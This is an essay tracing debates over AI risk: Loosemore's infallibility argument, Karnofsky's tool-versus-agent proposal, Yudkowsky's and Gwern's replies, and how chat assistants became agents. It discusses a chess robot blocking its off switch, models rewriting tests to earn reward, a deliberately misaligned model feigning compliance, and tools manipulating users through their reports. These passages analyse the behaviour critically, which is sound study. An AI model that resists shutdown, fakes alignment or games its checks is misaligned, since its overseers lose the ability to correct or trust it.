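2. Such a machine will know that its reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts are vague, its knowledge may be out of date, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short.
3. It decides that its instruction to make people happy requires a dopamine drip. Its programmers protest that the plan results from an error in its design, and everything it knows about people supports them.
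4. Under the Doctrine, it carries on as if its conclusion must be correct.
5. It therefore knows that it is fallible and behaves as if it were infallible, which is a contradiction.
6. A machine that could ignore so large a contradiction would have ignored others while it was developing, and would never have become superintelligent.
7. A machine intelligent enough to notice the contradiction would want to remove it. It would redesign itself to take as much context into account as possible, and so turn itself into a swarm relaxation system with secure checking code.

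Loosemore concluded that even the worst-designed logical AI would never become one of the three monsters. He thought this also made Omohundro's whole analysis of the basic AI drives "moot", because he believed only a machine governed by the Doctrine could be so single-minded.

IEET's version describes the redesign in more detail. The builders would recruit the AI to help improve its own design, and long before it had access to dopamine, it would report that its reasoning engine was unstable. It would recommend the redesign to avoid that instability, without any regard for human values. Loosemore also doubted that such an AI would get this far, because he believed that logical designs always produce systems less intelligent than people. He blamed these designs for the failure to build an AGI in nearly sixty years of research.

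Loosemore offered an article by Muehlhauser and Louie Helm as evidence that his opponents held the Doctrine. They had imagined a "Golem Genie" that has enormous power and recognises only precisely specified rules and values. He read this literalness as a plain statement of the Doctrine. But a genie that follows its rules literally doesn't have to think that it never makes mistakes, since it could doubt every belief it has about the world and still follow the rules.

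Loosemore was a little more cautious in the version he posted on LessWrong in 2015. He had predicted in the symposium paper's abstract that the AI would modify itself "to make itself safe", but in the later abstract he predicted that it would become less unstable and "(probably) safer".

### Knowing and caring

Loosemore had made much the same argument in an earlier essay, which Rob Bensinger answered on LessWrong in 2013. Loosemore wrote that a machine unable to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be just as confused about everything else. It would not know, for example, that running a million amps through its own circuits would destroy it. He concluded that such a machine could never become powerful enough to be dangerous.

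Bensinger replied that Loosemore had left out the possibility that the AI understands exactly what its makers meant but has no goal that gives it a reason to act on that knowledge. Intelligence improves the AI's understanding of the world, including what people want. The AI's utility function determines how it uses that understanding, and its makers wrote that function before it was intelligent.

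Bensinger thought people could not leave the problem of Friendly AI for a superintelligence to solve. He distinguished the superintelligence from the "seed", the simpler program that people write and that later improves itself. By the time a superintelligence can explain human values perfectly, the seed's goals have already shaped it. The makers could tell the seed to replace its values with friendly ones as soon as it is clever enough to know what those are, but they would still have to put into code what the seed should look for. If they got one criterion slightly wrong, it would improve itself toward the wrong target. If they did manage to make it care about what they really intended, Bensinger wrote, they would already have solved the problem.

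He also gave a reason to expect an AI's intelligence to improve when its values do not, which is the best answer to step 6 of Loosemore's argument. If an AI misjudges the strength of a bridge, the bridge falls down and the AI learns from the failure. It gets no similar correction for having the wrong goal, because a plan that achieves that goal is a success by the AI's own standard. An AI could therefore correct its errors of fact throughout its development without correcting its values. Its makers could still notice that its plans were odd and step in, so the answer also depends on Yudkowsky's point that some plans become possible only when the AI is too strong to correct.

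Another LessWrong reader illustrated the reply with evolution. Natural selection favored desires that led our ancestors to leave more surviving descendants. People who learn this do not usually decide that their love of music is an error and that they should have as many children as possible. They keep their desires, and nobody concludes that they are stupid or logically confused.

### The nanny's arithmetic

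Suppose a nanny AI can either put everybody on a drip or ask people what they would like and help them get it. Its utility function measures happiness crudely, giving the drip 100 and asking 70, so it chooses the drip.

The nanny's programmers now tell it that people will object. It believes them and raises its estimate of the chance of this from 50% to 100%. It has listened, admitted its mistake and updated its beliefs, as Loosemore said an intelligent machine must. But its utility function does not count objections, so the drip still scores 100 and asking still scores 70.

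Now suppose the designers had subtracted 50 from any plan to which people object. If p is the probability of an objection to the drip, and nobody objects to being asked, the drip scores

100 − 50p

and asking scores 70. The nanny prefers to ask whenever p is above 60%. With this utility function, the programmers' protest changes its choice.

| What the nanny's score includes | Chance it gives to an objection | Drip | Asking | Choice |
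|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness only | 50% | 100 | 70 | Drip |
| Happiness only | 100% | 100 | 70 | Drip |
| Happiness, minus 50 for an objection | 50% | 75 | 70 | Drip |
| Happiness, minus 50 for an objection | 100% | 50 | 70 | Asking |
| Happiness, minus 50 for an objection | 0%, because it sedates everyone first | 100 | 70 | Drip |

None of the rows contains a contradiction. In the second, the nanny believes that its designers made a mistake, that people hate the plan, and that the plan will produce the highest score, and all three beliefs are true. Loosemore's step 5 requires the nanny to believe that its designers intended the plan, which it has no reason to believe.

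The last row shows Yudkowsky's worry about the programmers' brains. A penalty for objections gives the nanny a reason to avoid offending people, but also a reason to keep them from speaking. If the penalty were 20 instead of 50, the nanny would go ahead with a drip that everyone hated, because it would score 80.

Loosemore's own rule, that the machine must ask before it acts, works better than a penalty because it forbids the drip and the sedation however well they score. The designers would then have to decide whom the machine should ask, how much it should tell them, and what to do if it can talk people into almost anything. Loosemore thought it unfair to object that designers might not think of all this. The stories are about an AI that goes wrong even though its designers tried to make it good, he wrote, so his opponents had to let the designers include a sensible fix. A commenter answered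 that the drip and the smiley faces were only illustrations, and that preventing each disaster somebody has thought of does not prevent the others.

The argument also fails against Omohundro's drives, which do not depend on the machine being overconfident. His chess robot expected to win 1,000 more games if it blocked its off switch, and to lose ten by doing so. If it doubted its own reasoning enough to cut the estimate of 1,000 to 100, it would still block the switch, because it would expect a net gain of 90 games from doing so and none from letting people turn it off. Doubt would change the robot's choice only if the robot were unsure whether it should be counting chess games at all.

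The redesign in step 7 has a related weakness. A logical AI might well want to reason more flexibly, since that would help it reach its goal. But if it kept the old goal, it would only become better at installing drips. For the redesign to make people safe, the AI would also have to give its programmers a veto over its goal, and Omohundro had argued that a goal-directed system would resist this. Loosemore answered that the contradiction had already refuted Omohundro's argument. Without the contradiction, he has no reason to expect the AI to grant the veto.

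### Infallible goals

Loosemore's paper was discussed at length on LessWrong in 2015. In one thread, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a commenter began by answering "No, it's not." The commenter agreed that the Doctrine was crazy but said Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser did not believe in it. They expected the AI to listen to people's protests, understand them and accept that its programmers regarded its goal as a mistake. "It just won't care," the commenter wrote, because nobody had programmed it to want what its programmers want.

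Loosemore, exasperated, said he had invented the Doctrine as a short name for what his opponents openly claimed, which was that an AI would keep to the literal reading of its goal despite massive evidence that this reading was inconsistent with everything else it knew about the goal. He added that when he talked to Omohundro at the symposium, Omohundro agreed at once that the Doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI they were all discussing. The thread contains only Loosemore's account of that conversation.

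Another commenter then suggested a better name, "value infallibility or goal infallibility", because the AI could be perfectly humble about its beliefs. If the nanny's instruction is to bring human brain chemistry as close as possible to a recorded sample, people can persuade it that it has misjudged the chemistry, but arguments about true happiness or human rights have no bearing on its goal. If its instruction is instead to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy, the programmers can persuade it that it misunderstood them, but nobody can persuade it to listen to the rest of humanity instead.

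This correction removes the contradiction. An AI can know that its reasoning is fallible and still never doubt its goal, because beliefs and goals are different things. A belief is right or wrong depending on how the world is. Whether a goal can be wrong in that sense, and for whom, is a hard question in ethics that Loosemore's argument from logic does not answer.

Someone else in the thread argued in his favour that whether an AI can revise its goals depends on how people build it. The first commenter's side replied that a system which can change what it values must use some process to do so, and that this process is then its fixed value. The critic thought this made the word "goal" meaningless. If a paperclip machine crashes because of a fault in its code, nobody says that crashing was its goal all along. This objection seems right. Programs always follow their code, but that doesn't mean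 they always pursue one stable goal, which the Institute's argument requires.

The same critic attributed the whole misunderstanding to two different ideas of what a goal is. One side pictured a huge mass of detail, such as "make humans happy" with a petabyte of data about what that means. The other pictured a short description that leaves the details for the AI to investigate or for people to supply. An AI with the second kind of goal has a reason to treat a protest as information about what the goal means, as Loosemore thought any intelligent system would.

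Loosemore eventually conceded that with certain planning mechanisms "you absolutely would get the crazy (to us) behaviors" that he had criticised. He was not worried, because he thought an AI built that way would behave incoherently throughout its development and would never learn enough to outsmart humanity. He had first claimed that the feared AI was logically impossible to take seriously, but now he was saying that engineers could build it and it would not be competent. The later claim is more plausible, and experience with real systems can test it.

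In the same exchange, Loosemore said that if he were designing the goals, he would either write a long, vague and generous description of friendliness that warned against extremes, or use a large number of constraints instead of a supreme goal. He added that he did not think goals written as sentences worked anyway.

### Real optimizers and real networks

Loosemore was right about how badly rigid formal systems can behave. A LessWrong commenter with long experience of numerical optimization recalled how George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented linear programming, tried to compute his ideal weight-loss diet. The result included 500 gallons of vinegar, which his wife could laugh off. The commenter pointed out that the computer had perfectly solved the problem as Dantzig stated it, but Dantzig had not thought to specify that nobody can drink 500 gallons of vinegar. The commenter feared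 that people would have less chance to laugh off such results as computers moved from proposing plans to carrying them out.

Loosemore answered that competent engineers build sanity checks into their systems. He imagined a scale of designs running from rigid logic to swarm relaxation. At the swarm relaxation end, such checks make up all of the system's work. His forecast that rigid logic would not lead to general intelligence has held up well. Neural networks, which now dominate the field, spread their knowledge over billions of numbers, most of which mean nothing individually. They are very good at using context, and nobody gives them goals written in logic.

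Language models are not quite what Loosemore had in mind, however. Developers train them on text and then on chosen examples and rewards, rather than leaving them to find their values by balancing constraints. Loosemore also blamed logical AI for a mistake that a trained network can make just as easily. The Institute's examples never depended on symbolic logic. The Army's tank detector and the detector of smiling faces in Yudkowsky's chapter were both neural networks, and both would have gone wrong because the training examples fitted more than one rule.

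Hibbard's forecast about understanding has held up even better. Language models have learned the human consensus on a vast range of subjects from what people have written. If asked whether a forced dopamine drip is what people mean by happiness, a good one will answer no and explain why, so anyone who thought a machine would have trouble grasping this was wrong.

Yudkowsky and Bensinger can reply that they did expect a superintelligence to understand human values, as their writing shows. But they expected this understanding to come too late, after the makers had fixed the AI's goals. Current models understand a great deal about human values while they are still weak enough for people to retrain them. Developers can therefore use a model's judgement to help train its successors, which was not possible when the seed was a program with no knowledge. Some readers on LessWrong also point out that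 Bensinger's warning was about an AI that follows a hand-written utility function too exactly, and that nobody writes such a function for a language model. His argument needs some changes before it applies to these systems.

A judge with good understanding can still make mistakes, and a strong optimizer would look for them. Suppose a model evaluates plans, and one in every million is a terrible plan that it wrongly approves. Someone who shows it ten plans has about a one in 100,000 chance of getting a terrible one approved. A system that searches a billion plans for the highest score will come across about a thousand of them. This is Yudkowsky's smiley-face problem with a far better classifier, and how serious it is depends on how hard the system searches and how often people correct the model.

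The other half of the reply to Loosemore was that a machine may understand what people want without acting on it. In a trained network, the reward has some of the influence that the utility function had in the old arguments. If developers reward a model whenever its program passes a set of tests, rewriting the tests earns the same reward as fixing the program. Depending on its training, a model could learn to rewrite the tests even if it knows that the user wants a working program.

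Anthropic made a deliberately misaligned version of Claude that knew what its testers wanted and planned only to look as if it complied. On Loosemore's account, a system with such a conflict between what it knows and what it does should either be too muddled to function or try to repair itself, but this one did neither. The model was far from superintelligent, so the experiment does not rule out his hope that much more capable systems would correct themselves. It does count against his claim that a machine which understands its makers' intentions and works against them is a contradiction in terms.

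## Holden Karnofsky's case for tools instead of agents

In a May 2012 post, Holden Karnofsky criticized the Singularity Institute for assuming that an AGI would be an agent AI, a system that chooses actions and carries them out. He expected a tool AI, which works out options and displays them but leaves people to act.

If Karnofsky was right, premise 1 fails, because a tool has no goal to maximise. Premise 5 becomes doubtful too, because people don't have to get everything right before they switch a tool on. They can reject its answer and adjust the program.

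Luke Muehlhauser read a draft of the post for the Institute. He replied that each of Karnofsky's complaints was either correct or mistaken for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. He put the complaint about tools in the second group.

### A Friendly AI that a hundred experts have checked

Before proposing tools, Karnofsky argued that the Institute's own plan would be dangerous even if nearly everything it hoped for came true. He imagined the Institute building a machine far more intelligent than people, writing a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, having a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument, and then switching the machine on. He put the chance of an outcome about as bad as one caused by an unfriendly AI at more than 90%.

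Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for this figure. He quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, who compared the plan with cryptography. Cryptographers prove that a scheme is secure, and then somebody finds a mistake in the proof or something its definition of security left out. This still happens after decades of research, and Dai did not think anyone would have decades to refine proofs about an AGI. A comment under Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) explained how a correct proof can fail. The proof treats a calculation as an abstract operation, but a real processor takes time to perform it, and an attacker who measures that time may be able to work out the secret key.

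Karnofsky thought Dai had understated the danger. Even if the code captured its programmers' values perfectly, those values might prove catastrophic in a way nobody foresaw. Or the goal might be safe, but the AI's model of the world might contain a flaw that nobody noticed until the AI had greatly changed its surroundings. By the Institute's own reasoning, a small error in any of these places could be fatal. Karnofsky's underlying intuition was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

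The 90% figure is still hard to defend. On this account four things have to go right: the proof, the match between its definitions and the programmers' values, the values themselves, and the AI's model of the world. If each had a 90% chance of going right, independently of the others, the machine would be safe about 66% of the time. For the machine to be safe less than 10% of the time, each would need a chance below about 56%, even after a hundred experts had looked for mistakes. Karnofsky did expect other kinds of failure that he hadn't thought of. But his conclusion holds even without the higher number, since a one-in-three chance of extinction is reason enough to leave the machine switched off.

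Yudkowsky partly agreed, writing that an AI would kill everyone under most of the goals that look plausible at first glance, even if somebody had proved that it would keep them. He considered such a proof necessary, but thought most of the safety had to come from choosing the right thing to prove. However, he disputed Karnofsky's confidence that a hundred capable people would choose wrongly. He pointed out that the human brain has hundreds or thousands of distinct areas, not trillions, which limits how complicated human wishes can be. He said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses.

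One commenter asked how anybody knew the problem was finite, and mentioned that hackers had recently broken into Google's Chrome browser by chaining 14 bugs. The condition about wrong guesses matters more. Under premise 5, people won't have free retries, so Yudkowsky had in effect agreed with Karnofsky about the value of feedback but disagreed about whether any design could provide it.

### Google Maps and the last line of the program

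Karnofsky's example of such a design was Google Maps, which plans routes much better than he does. It scores each possible route on factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. If he dislikes the route, he changes the settings and gets another. He granted that one could fit a utility function to the program's behaviour, as one can to any behaviour, but no single quantity drives it, and he saw no reason for it to trick him. He thought that nearly all software worked this way, or could. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, acted as an agent when it spoke its answers, but it could just as well have listed its best candidate answers with their scores.

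He described the two kinds of system as two sets of instructions:

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action would score highest on some measure, using a fixed set of data | The same |
| 2 | Show the user that action, its likely effects and some alternatives | Carry out that action |

Neither step in the tool's instructions is to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky considers it a mistake to describe the tool as wanting something.

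He had worked out this idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the Institute and had helped to create Skype. The record of their discussion, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), covers a phone call and about six weeks of emails, and it includes a sketch in code of what Karnofsky called the "Google Maps AGI". Its logic is as follows:

```
goal = work out what the user wants
best = nothing yet
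for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score = how well the outcome meets the goal
    if score is higher than the best so far:
        best = action
report(best)
```

Changing the last line of the tool's program to `execute(best)` turns it into an agent, and everything above that line stays the same. If the program compares routes of 35, 42 and 51 minutes, the tool displays the 35-minute route, and a driver who sees that it crosses a flooded ford can choose the 42-minute route instead. The agent takes the 35-minute route automatically and drives into the ford.

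Only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Karnofsky thought researchers might one day understand how humans turn data into predictions and run the same method on better hardware. Such a system could become superhuman overnight without rewriting its own code, much as computers overtook people at arithmetic.

Karnofsky's tool had no desires that anyone would need to restrain or design, unlike the Oracle AI that the Institute's supporters discussed, an AI restricted to answering questions. He knew of two versions of Oracle AI. One was an unfriendly agent that its makers had locked in a box. The other was an agent with a carefully designed desire to answer helpfully, which he thought would be about as hard to build as a Friendly AI.

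Karnofsky also thought tools could help make agents safe. Before giving an agent a utility function, people could run that function in a tool and read what the agent would do. That would supply the feedback that the Institute's plan lacked. He argued that if engineers understand a design well enough to write a Friendly goal into it by hand, they should also be able to replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report. If they don't understand it that well, as with a copied brain, they can't do either.

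### Tallinn's master program

Karnofsky had heard several arguments that a tool would not stay a tool. One was that an AGI would come from a program that rewrote its own code, and that such a program must be an agent. He accepted neither claim. Self-improving programs had produced few explosive gains so far, and a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement, or stop at a set level of ability, and come out as a better tool. He also thought a program able to improve its own general intelligence would probably already be clever enough to be enormously useful as a tool.

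Others objected that a tool would need to gather data, and that gathering data is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool could work with the data it had and tell people what else to collect and why. He added that once people had seen a particular kind of request turn out well many times, they could stop reviewing requests of that kind.

Karnofsky found one objection hardest to dismiss on technical grounds, which was that somebody might build an agent to get ahead of rivals in a race for power. He answered that a programmer who did this would already be ignoring ordinary caution out of greed, and would be unlikely to slow the project down to apply a theory of Friendliness. The remedy, in his view, would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This is a good argument against the Institute's research programme, but it gives no reason to expect that the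 agents won't be built.

To illustrate that weakness, Tallinn asked Karnofsky to imagine a trivial "master" program connected to the tool. The program repeatedly asks the tool which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, then sends whatever the tool recommends. The tool still only answers questions, but the pair is an agent with a lethal goal. Karnofsky accepted that such a connection would probably be easy to make. But he wrote that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects it to one, and that doing so was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

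Tallinn also foresaw that competition between the owners of such tools would put each under pressure to cut the time its system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner would probably use the tool to design superweapons and win before any race developed. He claimed that the danger of a tool in the hands of a greedy or malicious person would come from that person.

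Tallinn and Karnofsky also disagreed about the prediction step. Tallinn suspected that it contained all the hard problems. He asked what the system would do with a very hard mathematical question, and what would stop it from taking over more hardware to answer it. Karnofsky saw the step as a calculation on fixed data, with no instruction that could acquire anything. He said that people predict the results of actions without performing them, so a program could too.

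By the end of June, Tallinn had reduced Karnofsky's view to a chain of claims: the first AGI would be this kind of tool, it would have no side effects, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the chance that all of them were true at under 10% because there were so many, and at probably under 1% after weighing other evidence. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his position but close enough for their purposes. A year later, Karnofsky made the same complaint against the Institute, that too many conditions all had to hold.

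### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky first objected that Karnofsky had written as if the Institute's work would be useless to anyone building a tool. Yudkowsky compared this to supposing that someone who predicts sales for an orange company could not do so for a banana company. A tool and an agent both need a model of the world, he argued, and for both, someone must work out where the user appears in that model and what the user wants. He thought he would need nearly the same team for either project, apart from some specialists in self-modification.

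Yudkowsky also denied that a powerful tool could work like the loop in Karnofsky's code, because no computer can go through every possible action. Even a Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and a program that checked a billion of them every second would need nearly 1,400 years. Real planners take shortcuts, so their answers depend on the shortcuts as well as the goal. In Yudkowsky's account, researchers spent 15 years proving that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 finding a method that solves every position in 20 or fewer. He argued that no human brain could do this with its built-in ability to plan, and that people did it by inventing new programs. A tool that outperformed humanity would therefore have to be able to invent programs too.

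A tool's answers can also be hard to explain. A chess computer recommends a pawn move after searching a tree of billions of positions. A future tool might recommend a DNA sequence that will produce a protein to cure cancer, and nobody could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. The user would have to take such answers on trust. The obvious remedy is to require the program to give understandable answers, but Yudkowsky thought the danger began with that requirement.

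### The cheapest cure

His illustration came from a LessWrong commenter, Viliam Bur. A patient asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The program replies that he will die soon, that nothing can prevent it, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. The patient kills himself in despair, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

In an invented example, the program chooses among three reports and prefers the cheapest one that is at least 90% likely to end the disease.

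| Report | What the patient does | Chance that the disease goes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Take this drug" | Takes it | 95% | $20,000 |
| "Have this operation" | Has it | 90% | $50,000 |
| "You will die soon, whatever you do" | Kills himself | 100% | $0 |

The program picks the last report. The forecast is accurate as well, because the patient does die soon, although only because he read it. (Bur's wording had a flaw, since the program also told the patient that he would never be rid of the disease, but a slightly different sentence avoids this.)

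Karnofsky's code, as he wrote it, would not make this mistake. Its options are treatments, not reports, so it would choose the drug and print that choice without scoring the patient's reaction to the printout. The fatal option gets onto the list only when the designers ask for an explanation that the user will understand. The program then has to predict how different wordings will affect the reader and choose between them. Although it only displays text, it is now choosing actions by their effects on a person.

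Changing the measure creates a different problem. If the program aims for good results instead of accurate beliefs, it may choose a false report that leads the patient to do the right thing. If it aims for a happy patient, it may persuade him to take drugs. Yudkowsky did not say that any one of these failures was certain, but he argued that somebody still had to turn the English sentence "just make suggestions" into mathematics that did what the sentence meant.

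Karnofsky tried to express his idea mathematically in the comments. He took AIXI, a formal definition of an ideal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, and proposed a program that would calculate AIXI's best plan by a given measure without carrying it out. A fixed routine with no goal of its own would print the plan, and another would answer questions about the plan's effects. People would adjust the measure until the plan looked safe, then carry it out by other means. After enough successes, they might automate more of the process.

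Yudkowsky objected that AIXI's goals concern only its own sensory input, so nobody could ask it to plan for anything in the outside world. His objection to the printing routine applies far more widely. Two plans might both rescue his grandmother from a burning house, but one would destroy her music collection. Every plan has a huge number of effects, and a routine that listed them all would never finish. A routine that lists only the important ones must encode that music matters to her. The designers therefore still have to put human values into the machine to produce the summary.

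Yudkowsky's strongest point in his reply was that people may struggle to understand the recommendations of an AI that doesn't think as they do. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't think as he does either, and he couldn't make sense of its raw calculations, yet its map lets him see what it recommends and why. He said software developers solve this sort of problem all the time. Yudkowsky responded with the example of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict which films people would like. The winning entry blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to say why it recommended a film. Karnofsky suspected that the team did have ways to find out. Yudkowsky said that keeping parts of an AI understandable might be 30% of the difficulty in his own plans, and might be where they failed.

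### Was the tool the obvious choice?

Karnofsky was troubled that the Institute had published almost nothing about tools. Yudkowsky thought this unfair because so many people had their own solution that seemed obvious to them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge people with AIs, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, wanted machines that valued a certain kind of complexity. The pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky had not come up with the idea of tools, and it was not in the leading AI textbook. One commenter responded that two well-known AI researchers, Andrew Ng and Jeff Hawkins, did expect AI to develop as a tool. Yudkowsky's examples are a good excuse for the Institute's silence but little evidence of whether tools would work.

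Yudkowsky had a better reply to the claim that nearly all software is a tool. Computers reallocate their memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without human approval. Factory robots do the welding themselves, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds. People notice the programs that show them things, so they overestimate how common those programs are. Developers put a human in the middle when the human's contribution outweighs the delay, which Yudkowsky thought was usually not the case. He added that AI programmers were generally more interested in self-driving cars than in a better Google Maps. Karnofsky had thought that no reasonable person would be tempted to connect the two.

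### Oracles and dangerous plans

The Institute's allies had studied machines that only answer questions, known as Oracle AIs. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) found that even this limited design "presents considerable challenges". According to the LessWrong wiki page *Oracle AI*, they discussed how to confine such a machine physically, how it might manipulate the people who talk to it, and which questions would be safe to ask. Karnofsky had read the paper and thought it assumed from the start that the machine was an agent in a box.

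In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated tools separately from oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out commands; and sovereigns, which act on an open-ended mandate. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary, notes his remark that calculators are already narrow superintelligent oracles. A general oracle would be riskier because it might steer its users toward easy questions or help simplify the world to make it easier to predict.

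Bostrom worried that a tool's powerful search may come up with dangerous plans even if nobody gives the system a goal of its own. If somebody asks for the most reliable way to keep a factory running for a century, many of the best plans will involve controlling power supplies and rivals, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot blocks its off switch. In the follow-up discussion, *Superintelligence 16*, a reader summarized his argument as the view that a strong enough search is more or less a goal. Another view in the discussion was that tools are intuitively safer because people can see more of what the tools are doing, and that no agent will emerge while a general-purpose problem solver runs.

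A human reader can still reject a dangerous plan if the danger is visible. *Tools versus agents*, a LessWrong post, points out that such a plan will tell the user to fund a certain laboratory, email a certain politician or type a series of commands, and will not be headed "kill all humans". The user's safety then depends on how well the tool summarises the plan's consequences, as Yudkowsky's example of the music collection illustrates.

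Another post, *Tools want to become agents* (July 2014), argues that a tool may well recommend that its owner let it act as an agent. The best plan makes good use of all the owner's resources, and the most powerful of these is the AI itself. The tool could make this recommendation without scheming. The owner could refuse, but refusing would mean rejecting advice that may be correct.

### Why people would choose agents

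In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that most owners would not refuse to let an AI act without human approval. Gwern started from the time that human checking takes, which becomes the main source of delay as the AI improves. Suppose a job takes an hour, 50 minutes for planning and ten for checking and approving the plan. An AI that plans in five minutes cuts the job to 15 minutes, four times as fast. An AI that plans instantly cuts it to ten minutes, six times as fast, and no further improvement in the AI will help while the check remains. An owner who uses the five-minute planner and drops the check finishes twelve times as fast.

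Human checking may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, humans picked among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, in Gwern's account, human errors increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. People who follow a reliable system also lose the skill to notice when it is wrong.

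Gwern answered the Google Maps example by arguing that people really want to arrive without driving, not to get directions. Even as a tool, Google Maps acts on the world, because so many drivers follow its advice that it changes the traffic it is meant to predict.

He thought that agents would also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to study, how long to think about a question and which outside programs to use will learn more efficiently than one that receives whatever people give it. He also offered a short proof that the best agent can never do worse than the best tool, since an agent can always decline to act and just report. The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when to hold back, and it concerns only performance, so it doesn't show that agents are as safe as tools.

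The essay's economic argument has held up better than its argument about intelligence. Language models acquired most of their general ability by predicting a fixed body of text, which is a very passive way to learn. Gwern noted in a later addition that GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could imitate agents well. This also weakens the distinction between tools and agents. If text prediction alone can teach a system to behave like an agent, building a system without agency takes more than leaving out one instruction.

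### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

By then Karnofsky had largely given up the argument. He announced this in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016), on the blog of Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. A longer Open Philanthropy document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives his reasons.

Karnofsky changed his mind mainly because of what he learned about experts' views. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts. Since hardly any experts supported the Singularity Institute, he concluded that they must have strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to publish, and he guessed that the difference between tools and agents was one of them. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met people who worked in AI, he found that most of them had no such argument and were uninterested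 or afraid of looking unserious. When *Superintelligence* came out, he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it received a good deal of praise. None of the AI researchers he saw criticising it relied on anything like his own distinction, which made him doubt that the distinction mattered.

An idea may be sound even if few experts have had it, so this was a weak reason to drop the argument, just as Yudkowsky's list of people who never thought of tools was a weak reply to it. Karnofsky also had a technical reason. He had learned more about deep learning, which trains large neural networks, and reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding the results of their actions. With reinforcement learning, it might be much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. With both methods, it was extremely hard to see why a system produced its answers. In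 2012 he had thought both of these problems possible but unlikely.

Karnofsky came to think that tools were more likely to prove infeasible, though he did not decide they were hopeless. By early 2015 he accepted that an AI whose goals fail to match human values was a real danger. Open Philanthropy went on to fund research on that danger.

### From chat assistants to agents

The chat assistants that became popular from late 2022 resembled Karnofsky's tools much more than the Institute's agents. A person asked a question, the program displayed text, and the person decided whether to send the email or run the code. Karnofsky had expected AI to arrive in roughly this form. The assistants also gave developers years of experience with systems that could do little by themselves, the kind of feedback he had wanted instead of a theory worked out beforehand.

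Yet these assistants lacked the feature his case for safety relied on. In his design, the program scores possible actions, and a separate routine that nobody has optimised displays the result. A language model has no list of scored options for the user to inspect. Its developers also train it on people's ratings of its answers, so the scoring applies to the report itself. This is the condition in which the disease example goes wrong. The usual result is much milder than Bur's story, such as an assistant that flatters its users or sounds surer than it should, but an answer can still score well for reasons other than being true.

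Developers then connected the models to web browsers, files and other programs. The model proposes a step, a short program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. This is Tallinn's master program. It took very little extra code, as he had predicted, and companies sold it as a product. Karnofsky had wrongly expected people to hold back until they were very confident the connection was safe.

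He had a better idea of how the change would happen, with people reviewing each of the tool's requests and then dropping the reviews that never found a problem. Many coding agents work like this, asking the user to approve each command but offering a setting to stop asking. The pressure to use that setting is the one Gwern described, since approving every step of a long task would use up much of the time the agent saved.

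Karnofsky was right that a single instruction can separate a tool from an agent, but wrong to expect that people would leave the instruction alone. His idea was therefore a poor forecast of how AI would develop, but that doesn't make it a bad recommendation, and some people have since returned to it. In 2025, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" as an alternative to building agents. RAND, a research organisation, modelled the economic effects of restricting AI to assistive tools and compared them with those of a world of agents that can do any task as well as people and copy themselves.

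The old objections apply to any such return. A system that only answers questions still has to choose its answers, and a clever enough one could influence people through them. Its makers can reduce this risk by training it for accuracy and not rewarding it for what readers do next. But accuracy alone is not enough, because the forecast in the disease example was accurate. The system also has to ignore the effects of its own announcement.

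Competition is a harder objection, because it doesn't depend on any flaw in the design. A company that sells only tools will lose customers to one that sells agents, and a government may fear falling behind rivals that use them. A perfectly honest tool could also help somebody build an agent, or become part of one when they write Tallinn's short program around it. In 2012 Karnofsky answered that preventing this was a matter of security, meaning measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Returning to tools would require those measures now, when companies already sell agents and many customers rely on them.

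## The charge that the argument could not be tested

In the 2012 post where he argued for designing AI as a tool, Karnofsky also complained that the Institute's argument was too vague to rebut properly. Other critics had made similar complaints since at least 2010, often without distinguishing three objections: that no observation could refute the argument, that no evidence supported it, and that it had too many steps.

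An argument can have any one of these faults without the others. A theory cannot be refuted if its holder treats every missing document as proof of a cover-up. A forecast of rain in Memphis on 4 March 2060 has no evidence behind it, but anyone alive that day can check it. A forecast that a fair coin will land heads six times in a row is based on solid knowledge of coins and takes a minute to check, but it has a 63 in 64 chance of being wrong.

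### A castle in the air

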